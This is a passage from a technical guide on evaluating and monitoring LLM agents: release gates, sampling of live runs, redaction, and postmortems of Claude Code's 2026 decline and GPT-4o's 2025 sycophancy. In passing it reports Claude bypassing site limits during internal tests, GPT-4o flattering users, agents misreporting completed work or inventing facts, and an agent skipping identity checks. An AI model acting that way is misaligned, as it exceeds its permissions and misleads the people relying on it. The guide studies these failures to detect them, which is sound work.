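| Rerun each failed task three times; block if any rerun fails | 3% | 100% | 45% |
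| Rerun each failed task three times; block if two or more reruns fail | 0.03% | 100% | 25% |

With the 97% threshold, a change that completely broke one task would still pass 92% of the time. Rerunning failures is much better and adds little work, because an unchanged agent fails only one task per run on average. The gate with the stricter rerun rule still misses a half-broken task more often than not, but if the fault remains in the next three commits, the chance of catching it at least once rises to about 90%.

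Passing reruns shouldn't clear a change if the agent has taken an action the shop forbids. If the agent skips the identity check in 1% of refunds and the shop handles 1,000 refunds a month, about ten refunds a month go to people whose identity it hasn't checked. The fault is real even if the test fails only occasionally. The gate should block the change after one confirmed unverified refund, however many reruns pass. If changing the prompt can't make the agent meet that standard, the agent needs the guardrail.

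The team should also exclude reruns from the pass rate it reports. Rerunning each failure once makes an agent that succeeds 75% of the time appear to succeed 94% of the time.

For the overall score, the shop can block a change when the paired comparison shows a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. At a one-sided level of 5%, this rule will wrongly block about three of every 60 harmless changes checked in a month. It will also let small losses through, and ten changes that each lower the score by one point would together lower it by ten. Comparing each new version with the last release, as well as with the version just before it, makes such a decline easier to see.

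A new model justifies a stricter rule because it can affect everything the agent does. The shop can ask for evidence that the new model isn't much worse, rather than for evidence that it is worse. For example, it might require the whole confidence interval to lie above −3 points. A small test would then fail because its interval was too wide, and the shop would have to run more tasks before switching. That is reasonable for a change that happens a few times a year, but requiring it for every change would halt everyday work.

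### Environments that change the score

All these calculations assume that each failure is the agent's fault and that trials don't affect one another. If a refund from an earlier trial is left in a shared database, an agent that does nothing can pass, and a good agent can fail because it rightly refuses to pay the customer again. Anthropic also warns that several trials can fail for one shared reason, such as the machine running out of memory. Counting those failures as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

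Memory limits can change a score even when each trial has its own environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares runs of the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. When the system stopped any trial that exceeded this amount, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. That share fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended amount and to 0.5% with no limit.

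Changes in the error rate only partly explained changes in the score. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation made no clear difference to the score, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised the score by almost four more points, although errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent used the extra memory to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In one task on statistical networks, some models begin by installing large software packages, which works with generous memory but crashes with a tight limit. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The score differed by six points between the strictest setting and no limit, which is more than many of the gaps between leading models.

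Anthropic recommends setting two resource levels for each task: a guaranteed minimum and a higher ceiling at which the system stops the trial. On Terminal-Bench, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount removed most of the crashes without making the tasks easier. Other tests need their own ceiling. On SWE-bench, giving agents five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless the setups match. The shop can be less cautious with its own gate if it runs both versions on the same machines at the same time. The refund agent needs little memory, but it could easily hit time limits. Anthropic's researchers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, though they didn't measure the effect. But an agent that runs out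 of time because it looked up the same order 40 times has failed, so CI should check the trace before recording a timeout as an infrastructure error.

Internet access can make a test too easy. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that Opus 4.8 Max's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the model could no longer look up published fixes online or in the project's history.

Live services also make results hard to repeat, and a mistake during a test can affect real people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

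Stand-ins avoid these problems, but they can go out of date. If the shop's payment provider changed its responses, the stand-in would keep giving the old ones and every refund test would still pass. Many payment providers offer a sandbox, a practice version of their service that moves no real money. The shop can send a few requests to the sandbox every day and compare the responses with the stand-in's. When they differ, someone should update the stand-in and run the refund tests again.

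## Watching live runs for changes the tests miss

Even with up-to-date stand-ins, a team may test only the requests it thought of. Production monitoring includes the rest by measuring live runs through sampled grading, user signals and operating figures such as cost and delay. It finds a problem only after a customer has run into it, but it covers conversations, accounts and outages that no test contains.

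### Judging runs without a known answer

The shop's refund rules apply to every live run, so code can check them without an expected answer. The shop should look up each announced refund a day later, because the payment service can drop a request after accepting it, as it did with the kettle refund. The judge that looks for unexplained refusals doesn't need an expected answer either, so it also works on live runs. *AI Evals* suggests running cheap checks on every trace and an expensive judge on a nightly sample.

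Other evidence comes from what customers and staff do next, and from the agent's running costs:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections and complaints | Problems nobody foresaw, with a real example | Customers who leave without a word, and errors in their favour |
| Handovers to staff | Requests the agent can't handle | Requests it should have handed over but didn't |
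| Retries and repeat messages | Replies that didn't solve the problem | Customers who gave up after one try |
| Abandoned conversations | Frustration or long waits | Whether the customer left angry or satisfied |
| Cost, delay and tool errors | Loops and failing services | Quick, cheap, wrong answers |

Several of these figures can improve when the agent gets worse. If the agent refused disputed refunds instead of handing them to staff, handovers, costs and delays would all fall. The shop would notice only if it also counted the customers who wrote again about the same order within a week. Complaints won't help the shop catch breaches of the identity rule, because an impostor who receives someone else's refund won't report it.

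Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and users rarely explain what went wrong. A complaint is much more useful if a team can connect it to a trace, a version and a machine. In autumn 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent, although the team's own use and headline metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* explains that the team planned to link each report to the servers and hardware behind it, so that a cluster of bad reports could point to a faulty configuration.

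What people do with an agent's work is often better evidence than their ratings of it. The developers of the programming assistant Copilot tracked whether programmers accepted its suggestions and whether they kept the code afterwards. The shop could count how often staff reverse the agent's decisions, although that would miss bad decisions that nobody reviewed.

### Guardrails and evaluators

A guardrail acts during a run and can stop it, while an evaluator scores the run afterwards. Husain and Shankar describe guardrails as simple checks for clear-cut, serious failures, usually with only a few milliseconds to run. They say teams treat a false alarm as a product bug because it blocks a real customer.

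The identity rule makes a good guardrail because code can apply it instantly. The refusal judge is a poor choice because it takes seconds to run and, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would block nearly 500 good replies a month if it had to approve all 10,000 of the shop's conversations. Husain and Shankar would consider using a slow judge during a run only for the few borderline cases that faster checks can't settle.

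A guardrail can also hide a change in the agent. Suppose the refund tool normally rejects two unverified requests a day, but rejects 20 after a prompt change. The agent has started skipping the verification step, but a check of outcomes won't detect this because every completed refund is still verified. The shop should therefore log and count the rejections. It should also read some of them, because the guardrail may be rejecting customers who were verified.

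### Telling a changed agent from changed users

A live pass rate can fall because the agent got worse or because customers began asking for harder things. Here is how the shop's pass rate might change after a holiday, with each kind of request's share of traffic in brackets:

| | Simple requests | Complex requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the holiday | 95% (80%) | 70% (20%) | 90% |
| Afterwards, same agent | 95% (60%) | 70% (40%) | 85% |
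| Afterwards, worse agent | 94% (60%) | 66% (40%) | 82.8% |

In the second row, the total falls by five points although the agent is exactly as good as before. In the third row, both the agent and the mix have changed. To separate them, the shop can apply the old mix to the new pass rates:

0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 66% = 88.4%

With the old customer mix, the agent would have fallen from 90% to 88.4%, so the agent accounts for 1.6 points of the 7.2-point fall and the change in mix accounts for the other 5.6. If the shop used the new mix as its standard, the agent would account for 2.2 points and the change in mix for 5. Both calculations are legitimate, but the shop should use the same one every time so that its charts don't change just because the method did.

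The method depends on sorting requests by something the agent can't influence. If the shop counted every conversation of more than six messages as complex, a worse agent would need more messages to handle simple requests, and some of them would be counted as complex. The drop would then look like a change in customers. The first message and the order record are safer to sort by, because both exist before the agent does anything.

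Requests can also change within a category. Complex requests may be harder after a holiday than before it, and reweighting won't correct for that. Companies with enough traffic can study their users in more detail. Anthropic, for example, ran a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people to see how they used the tool.

A more reliable method is to keep a small random share of customers on the old version, so that both versions serve the same holiday crowd and use the same payment service. If only the new version's results fall, the new version is probably at fault. If both fall together, the shop should check for changes in its customers, the services it relies on and the model provider. The daily run of the regression suite also helps find the cause, since its requests never change.

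### Alert thresholds and their delays

Husain and Shankar recommend tracking a confidence interval for each live figure and investigating when its lower bound crosses a threshold. Suppose the shop's judge grades 100 random conversations a day and normally flags 10% of them. The lower bound of the usual 95% interval rises above 10% when the judge flags 18 or more. The shop would then have to wait this long, on average, for an alert:

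| True flag rate | Chance of an alert each day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 1% | 100 days |
| 12% | 5% | 20 days |
| 15% | 24% | 4 days |

With the settings in the first row, the shop would get about four false alarms a year. If it set up the same alert for each of five kinds of request, with 100 graded conversations each, it would get about 18 false alarms a year. Lowering the threshold would detect real changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

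The shop could instead test each week's 700 conversations together. That would cut the false alarms to about one a year and find the two-point rise about as quickly, but the shop usually wouldn't detect a five-point rise until the end of the week. Using a daily alert for sudden failures and a weekly one for slow decline is a reasonable compromise. Neither is suitable for unverified refunds, where the shop should check every run and investigate the first case.

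Some signals are delayed. The shop can't count the customers who write again within a week until that week is over, so an alert based on repeat messages will always be at least a week late for some customers.

### Gradual rollouts and A/B tests

In a gradual rollout, a team gives a new version to a small share of users, watches the results and then widens the release. This mainly limits how many people a fault harms. Finding the fault is harder, especially for a small company. The shop handles about 33 refunds a day, so a 5% rollout would include about 12 refunds in a week. If the new version mishandled one refund in 100, the team would have about an 11% chance of seeing even one case that week.

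A new version needs time as well as traffic, because some faults appear only when a customer comes back the next day, a memory file grows too large or a stored login expires. A soak period, in which the team leaves the new version at one stage for several days before widening the release, gives these faults time to appear.

An A/B test assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares the results. Random assignment removes differences in the mix of users, which before-and-after comparisons can't do. The shop should assign each customer once, so that someone who returns doesn't switch versions in the middle of a dispute.

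A/B tests can be slow. The shop would need about 680 conversations on each version to detect a fall from 90% to 85% with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Collecting them would take about four days if it counted every conversation, but about six weeks if it counted only refunds. Anthropic likewise warns that A/B tests take days or weeks and often don't explain why a metric changed. They also measure only the outcome the team chose, which may not be the one that matters most to its users.

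### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The three changes behind Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 all got past Anthropic's tests, but different evidence would have revealed each one sooner.

The first change was to effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does on a request. This includes how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). In February Anthropic had set the default to high for its new model, Opus 4.6. Some users then waited so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March the company lowered the default to medium, which had been slightly less intelligent but much faster in its tests, and told users in a message inside the program.

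Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April, after more complaints, it changed the default back to high. It chose an even higher default for Opus 4.7, which came out later that month.

The cause of this decline was already known because Anthropic had announced it. The number of users who kept the default didn't show how much they minded it, since many people never change a default and some don't know it exists. One user on Hacker News didn't notice the change until the output got much worse, and lost about a day's work. An A/B test of the two defaults could have measured the harm before the full release if it had tracked how often people threw away or redid the agent's work.

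The bug that discarded earlier reasoning shipped on 26 March and was much harder to find. Anthropic keeps a temporary copy of each conversation so that the next request costs less to process. That copy has usually expired after an hour of inactivity, so the company meant to clear old reasoning once at that point to make the session quicker and cheaper for the user to resume. Instead, the code cleared it on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current work.

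Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because each deletion made the temporary copy useless and the system then had to process more text in full.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public versions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. The company says users made the repairs possible by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples.

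Sessions left idle for an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case, are normal for some users. Simon Willison, a software developer, had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. A simple test could have covered idle sessions by moving the clock forward two hours, sending three messages and checking that the third request still contained the reasoning from the first. If a chart of processing costs in live use had shown resumed sessions on a separate line, that line would probably have jumped soon after 26 March. In a chart of all sessions together, the jump would have been smaller and easier to dismiss.

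Anthropic deployed the brevity instruction on 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7, after weeks of internal tests without a regression. The new model tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic doesn't link particular complaints to the instruction.

Anthropic found this problem through tests rather than from users. During its investigation, it removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations than it had used before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It gives no margin of error, and measuring a drop that small well takes hundreds of tasks, but chance is a less likely explanation because both models showed the same drop. Running the broader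 set before 16 April would have been the simplest way to catch the problem. Live results for Opus 4.6 could have isolated the instruction's effect because nothing else about that model changed, whereas results for Opus 4.7 alone would have mixed it with the effects of switching to a new model.

### What users' own records added

For weeks, Anthropic publicly attributed the complaints to the effort setting. When reporters asked about them in mid-April, the company pointed to a March post explaining how to change the setting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some customers felt "gaslit" and cancelled their subscriptions. Many suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, which it denied.

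Reading traces soon showed that the effort setting couldn't fully explain the problem. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, at first defended medium effort on Hacker News (as bcherny), calling it a "sweet spot" for most users. A user then sent him five sessions, all run at high effort. The turns in which the agent invented facts, such as a version number, contained no reasoning. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature from February that lets the model decide how much to reason. The postmortem doesn't list it among the three causes, so it is unclear how much it contributed.

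Some users had saved session files, which are better evidence of past behavior than memory. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that the agent had moved from researching code before changing it to editing straight away. It also found less reasoning, but that finding is weaker because, as Cherny pointed out, Claude Code had stopped saving visible reasoning in February. A count from saved files could therefore fall even if the model was thinking as much as before. That change doesn't affect counts of files read and edited.

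A change in what the software records can look exactly like a change in what the agent does, so a team monitoring an agent should mark both kinds of change on its charts. The team also needs records from before the decline. In bcherny's thread, a user called noxa, who claimed to have written the report under discussion, could make the comparison only because they had old logs that the program's default settings would have deleted.

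The timing of complaints was less informative. Anthropic had reversed the effort change and fixed the reasoning bug by 10 April, and it didn't add the brevity instruction until 16 April. Fortune (2026) was covering the controversy on 14 April, when none of the three faults should have affected anyone with an up-to-date program. News coverage and public anger lag behind the problems that cause them, so a team that looked only at the week of the loudest complaints could easily have missed the cause.

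### Anthropic's changes afterwards

In its 23 April postmortem, Anthropic promised that more staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and further test individual lines. Instructions meant for one model would apply only to that model. Any change that might trade intelligence for something else would get a soak period, broader tests and a gradual rollout.

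Anthropic also improved its automatic code reviewer. When given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the reasoning bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 wasn't publicly available until three weeks after the bug shipped, so customers couldn't have used it then.

These measures are best suited to catching problems like the brevity instruction. They would have helped less with the reasoning bug, since staff had missed it even in public versions, and a gradual rollout reveals such a bug only if someone compares resumed sessions with others. The postmortem doesn't include any new live measure that would make that comparison.

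### Two incidents from 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before, with faults in its servers instead of its product. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error on 5 August 2025 sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. Even if all of those requests had failed, the overall pass rate would have moved by less than a point. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August increased the misrouting, and two days later the error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages were then likely to go there too.

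Two other bugs, introduced in late August, damaged how some models chose words. One put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because its models often recover from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and nobody immediately connected the surge of complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, noted that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, which helps explain why companies can be slow to believe them. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. That made sense for faulty servers, but the failures of 2026 were in Claude Code itself, so tests of the model alone would have missed them.

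In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well on fixed tests and that the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because it trusted the favourable results.

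OpenAI's A/B tests were weak evidence because they partly measured what the company had trained the model to produce. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, and the A/B tests counted the same kind of ratings. A flattering answer can get a thumbs-up and still serve the user badly. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

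The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April, which left little time for signals that take longer to appear. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to blocking a launch based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good.

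## Choosing which production runs to review and keep

User feedback covers only some live runs, and nobody has time to read all the rest. At two minutes each, the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations would take about 330 hours to read. Reviewers therefore read a sample, and how they choose it determines which questions they can answer from it.

### Four ways to draw a sample

| Design | Which runs it picks | Best for | Main weakness |
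|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Any run, with equal probability | Estimating how often the agent fails | A small sample misses rare cases |
| Stratified | A set number from each type of user or workflow | Covering small groups | Overall rates are wrong without weights |
| Triggered | Runs with a complaint, a grader's flag or a tool error | Collecting examples of failures | Misses failures that set off no trigger |
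| Clustering and outlier search | Some from each group of similar runs, plus runs that fit no group | Finding new kinds of failure | Many odd runs are perfectly good |

If 1% of the shop's conversations are with businesses that order in bulk, a random sample of 200 conversations will include two of these on average, with a 13% chance of including none. A stratified sample could take 50 from that group.

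A trigger saves time only if the runs it picks fail more often than the others. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the company's published rules for model behaviour. In one, the user had asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and the code deleted entire rows of data. The mistake would have been hard to spot without the user's reaction. The gain is still modest, because if one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation, a reviewer would have to read about 500 of the flagged ones to find a case. The models also found problems that the users didn't seem to have noticed, which a search through complaints would miss.

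Clustering can find runs to review even when no user is upset. *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic* (Prakash, 2026) recommends grouping similar interactions, much as OpenAI's macro evals do, then labeling each group with its most distinctive words. The grouping algorithm, HDBSCAN, leaves some runs unassigned because they resemble too few others. Reviewers should read some of these, since a new kind of failure may first appear as one or two odd runs. They can also sort runs by length or number of tool calls, although *AI Evals* warns that an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality. For example, a customer who returns six items will have a long conversation even if the agent handles it perfectly.

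Husain and Shankar suggest exploring widely at first, relying more on triggers as the team learns what to look for, and keeping some random traces in every batch. They recommend reviewing at least 100 new traces per cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 traces, mostly outliers, each week in between.

### Keeping or dropping whole runs

A busy company may also want to store only a sample of its traces. It should keep or drop each run as a whole. The kettle run has five spans, and if the recording software kept each span independently with a probability of 10%, it would keep all five in only one of every 100,000 such runs, on average. If it dropped only the `verify_identity` span, the trace would look the same as one from a refund issued without an identity check.

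The software can choose whether to keep a run when it starts (head sampling) or after it ends (tail sampling). Head sampling needs less storage because the software never stores the runs it drops. But it can't take the result into account, so a shop that keeps 5% of its runs this way loses the records of about 95% of its failed runs. With tail sampling, the shop can keep every run that had a tool error or a rejected refund and a random 5% of the rest, but it has to hold all of a run's spans until the run ends.

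Some evidence arrives even later. The shop checks announced refunds after a day, and a customer might take three days to complain. To use these signals, the shop would have to hold full traces, including the personal data in them, for perhaps a week before deciding which to keep. It also needs a time limit for runs that never finish, because if the software waited for an end signal before keeping anything, it would lose the runs that crashed.

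With each trace, the shop should store the probability that the run would be kept. Suppose 300 of a month's 10,000 runs set off a trigger, and the shop keeps all of them plus 5% of the other 9,700. Then 38% of the 785 stored runs set off a trigger, compared with 3% of live runs. Without the probabilities, someone who opened the archive a year later could easily mistake it for normal traffic.

### What complaints leave out

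Consider a company with 100,000 runs, of which 2,000 drew complaints. Its reviewers read 200 runs from each group:

| | Runs | Read | Failures found | Failure rate | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 1,200 |
| No complaint | 98,000 | 200 | 8 | 4% | 3,920 |

Pooling the two samples gives 128 failures in 400 runs, or 32%. This is far too high, because runs with complaints make up half of the sample but only 2% of the traffic. Weighting each group by its real size gives the correct estimate:

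0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 4% = 5.12%

Each run that the reviewers read from the complaint group represents 10 runs, and each run from the other group represents 490. Of the estimated 5,120 failures, more than three quarters (3,920) drew no complaint, so a company that fixed every problem its customers complained about could still have most of its failures left.

The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the eight failures in the second group. The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 3% to 9%. Even at the bottom of that range, well over half of the failures drew no complaint.

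Drawing 400 runs at random from all the traffic would have made the margin of error on the failure rate about a fifth smaller, but the sample would have contained only about 20 failures. The equal split found 128, which is much better for learning what goes wrong. Before drawing a sample, the team has to decide whether it has more need of a precise failure rate or of many failures to study.

### Failures too rare to find by chance

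An agent may still fail sometimes even if reviewers find no failures in 1,000 random runs. If it failed in 0.3% of runs, they would have a 5% chance of seeing none (0.997^1,000). As a rule of thumb, no failures in n runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/n. For the shop, 0.3% would be 30 bad conversations a month.

By the same arithmetic, a team needs to read about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs (solving 1 − 0.999^n = 0.95 for n). For the shop, that is about 100 hours of reading. If an LLM judge does the reading and misses a fifth of failures, it has to read about 3,750 runs.

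Large companies can look for much rarer events. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a behaviour with a rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 100,000 conversations. But a single case gives only a rough estimate of the rate, because one case in 100,000 is compatible with any rate from about 0.00003% to 0.006%, a roughly 200-fold range.

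Code already checks every refund against the identity rule, so sampling matters for failures that only a reader or a judge can recognise.

A recorded run also shows only one of the replies the agent might have given. A request that went well yesterday might go badly one time in 1,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that with billions of queries a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur, and proposes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single query. The method uses importance sampling rather than simply asking the model the same thing over and over. Importance sampling also works for choosing runs from a log.

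### Steering the sample with a classifier

Importance sampling takes more samples from where a rare event is more likely, then corrects for the uneven sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the correction as re-weighting the samples, which gives an unbiased estimate for the original distribution. When choosing runs from a log, reviewers can use a classifier to select those likely to contain the event more often, then weight each selected run by one divided by its probability of selection.

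Suppose that in 20 of the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations, the agent promises something the shop can't deliver, such as a replacement for a discontinued kettle. A random sample of 500 would contain one such conversation on average, and more than a third of the time it would contain none. Now suppose a classifier scores every conversation, and the 500 highest scores include 16 of the 20 failures. The shop reads 250 of those 500 and 250 of the other 9,500:

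| | Conversations | Failures among them | Read | Weight of each | Failures found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 500 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 8 |
| Other scores | 9,500 | 4 | 250 | 38 | 0.1 |

For the same amount of reading, the shop finds about eight failures instead of one. Multiplying by the weights gives an estimate that averages 20, the true number. In most months, though, the estimate will be close to 16, because the reviewers will find none of the four failures with lower scores. About one month in ten they will find one, and the estimate will jump to about 54. Reading more of the low-scoring conversations would make the estimate vary less but turn up fewer failures.

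The shop shouldn't read only the high-scoring runs to save time, because it would never see the other four failures. Weighting can't account for runs that had no chance of being selected. Those four might also be a kind of failure that the classifier can't detect.

A classifier that selects runs for review has to use little enough compute to score every run. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes one for logged conversations that scores 14 categories of harm in a single pass without generating any text. When limited to flagging 5% of safe items, it caught 93.2% of harmful responses, compared with 65.7% for the next best model. If one response in 1,000 were harmful, about one in 55 of its flagged responses would be, so a reviewer would find harmful ones about 18 times as fast as by reading at random. Reasoning models prompted to do the same job got much worse under the 5% limit because their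 probabilities bunched near 0 and 1. Choosing which runs to review requires scores in between.

A team can also combine a fast classifier with a judge that needs more computing. OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) uses logistic classifiers and reasoning models to find the most valuable data for safety evaluation. A logistic classifier turns a vector into a probability with so little computing that it can score millions of conversations, and the reasoning model then reads only a few. The word "recursively" suggests repeated rounds, in which new labels improve the next search. *AI Evals* describes a smaller version of that idea, in which a coding agent adjusts its search for failures each time a reviewer adds a label. If a team changes its classifier between rounds, it has to record each round's selection probabilities, or it can't calculate the weights.

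A team can use one weighted sample to answer several questions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a production system that uses a classifier to help draw a single sample, has a language model label it, and estimates separate rates by viewer location, content age and other categories. The shop could also break down its sample by country or product, although the estimate for a category with only a few runs would have a very wide interval.

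### Why past failures make a misleading test set

After reviewing a run, the team can turn it into a test case. The team may want to use only failures, since each one is a known problem. OpenAI similarly uses challenging examples from production for the safety tests in its *GPT-5.6* report. It introduced this kind of test because models had nearly reached the top score on its older ones.

Difficult cases are good for measuring progress, but scores on them don't measure how often users encounter failures. In OpenAI's *GPT-Live* report, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.84 on a set of adversarial mental-health prompts. This doesn't mean that it mishandles 16% of live mental-health conversations, and the report warns against using such scores to judge safety across all production traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that ordinary production conversations predicted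 a new model's failure rates better than adversarially selected ones did.

A set of failures can also mislead a team that only wants to compare two versions. Suppose the old prompt fails on 5% of requests, all of them gift refunds, and the new prompt also fails on 5%, all of them warranty claims. On 50 failures collected from the old prompt, the old version passes none and the new one passes all 50, even though both fail equally often across all requests.

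Chance alone can produce the same illusion of improvement. If every request had a 5% probability of failing, someone who collected 50 failures and reran the unchanged agent on them would see about 47 passes.

### One set for ordinary use and one for failures

The shop therefore needs two sets and should report their scores separately. The first set represents ordinary use. The shop could draw 300 runs at random from recent traffic, using the stored probabilities to correct for the effect of its triggers. If about 5% of runs fail, 300 runs give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Building this set takes a lot of work because most of the runs have no known answer, so someone has to write criteria for each.

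The shop shouldn't remove similar requests from this set. If 40% of customers ask where their parcel is, 40% of the set should be about parcels. To save money, the shop can run a repeated request once and give it more weight.

The second set contains past failures and supplies the capability and regression suites. The shop should remove duplicates from this set. If 40 of 100 cases involved the same forgotten identity code, one small repair would raise the score by up to 40 points. The shop should sort cases by cause as well as by wording, because two customers can write nearly the same message and expose different faults. Software can suggest likely duplicates by comparing vectors, and a person can decide which cases to remove. The shop could keep up to three variants of each fault.

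To keep the second set useful, the shop should add a failed run only if a person has confirmed the failure, the released agent fails again within ten trials, and the set has room for another variant of that fault. It should waive the second condition for serious failures, because an unverified refund that occurs once in 100 runs will usually not reappear in ten. It should also add new kinds of failure quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some staff used a model built for long tasks, they ran into failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

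The failure set grows whenever the agent fails in a new way, but the representative set needs scheduled updates. The shop could replace 75 of its 300 tasks each month. Each task would then stay for four months, and consecutive months would share 225 tasks. A change in the score on the shared tasks is evidence that the agent has changed. If the same version of the agent scores differently on the 75 new tasks than on the 75 they replaced, customers may be asking for different things, though a gap of a few points between groups this small could easily be chance.

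Some teams may not need monthly replacement. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often recent OpenAI models fail in ChatGPT. Although the conversations were two to three years old, the predicted rates were off by a factor of only 3.6 on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure that mostly affect agents, such as misreporting completed work. WildChat contains little agentic work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. Its age seems to have mattered less than the kinds of use it left out. If the shop gives its agent a new job, such as arranging repairs, it should add those conversations to the set without waiting for the next scheduled refresh.

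## Removing personal data without breaking the test

Conversations from live use contain customers' personal data, so the shop has to redact them before copying them into its test sets. Redaction means removing or replacing personal and secret data. It can go wrong by leaving a customer identifiable or by removing the detail that made the agent fail.

### What a trace contains besides the customer's message

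A customer's message that a kettle arrived broken reveals very little, but `lookup_order` may return their full name, address, phone number and earlier purchases. The trace may also contain the identity code, an access token for the payment service, files the agent retrieved, and a photo of the kettle beside its address label. Some of this data may be about people who never contacted the shop, such as a gift's recipient.

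The model's recorded reasoning can repeat any of this. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) measured how 11 kinds of personal data leaked into the reasoning of six models, and some leaks got past the LLM judges used as filters.

The same value often appears in several places. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) describes prompts for a biology model in which one identifier appeared in a file name from one tool and in a field from another. Editing only the obvious field would have left the copy in the file name. The shop's kettle test has the same problem, because order number 4417 is in both the customer's message and the file name `order-4417.sql`.

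### Three places to redact

The shop can redact a trace before it leaves the application, when the tracing system stores it, or when someone copies it into a test set.

| Where | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| In the application | The tracing vendor's copy and every later one | Nobody can recover a detail that a bad rule removed |
| On storage | Stored traces, even if one application has no filter | The data has already left the application |
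| On entry to the test set | The code repository, test logs and everyone who can read them | The original stays in the trace store until the shop deletes it |

Langfuse's *PII masking patterns for LLM applications* recommends first removing personally identifiable information (PII) in the application, because data removed there can't leak later. It suggests adding a central filter on storage when a company can't rely on every team to set up its own, although that filter has less information about what each field means. Neither filter changes what the model provider receives, so data the provider must not see needs another filter in front of the model.

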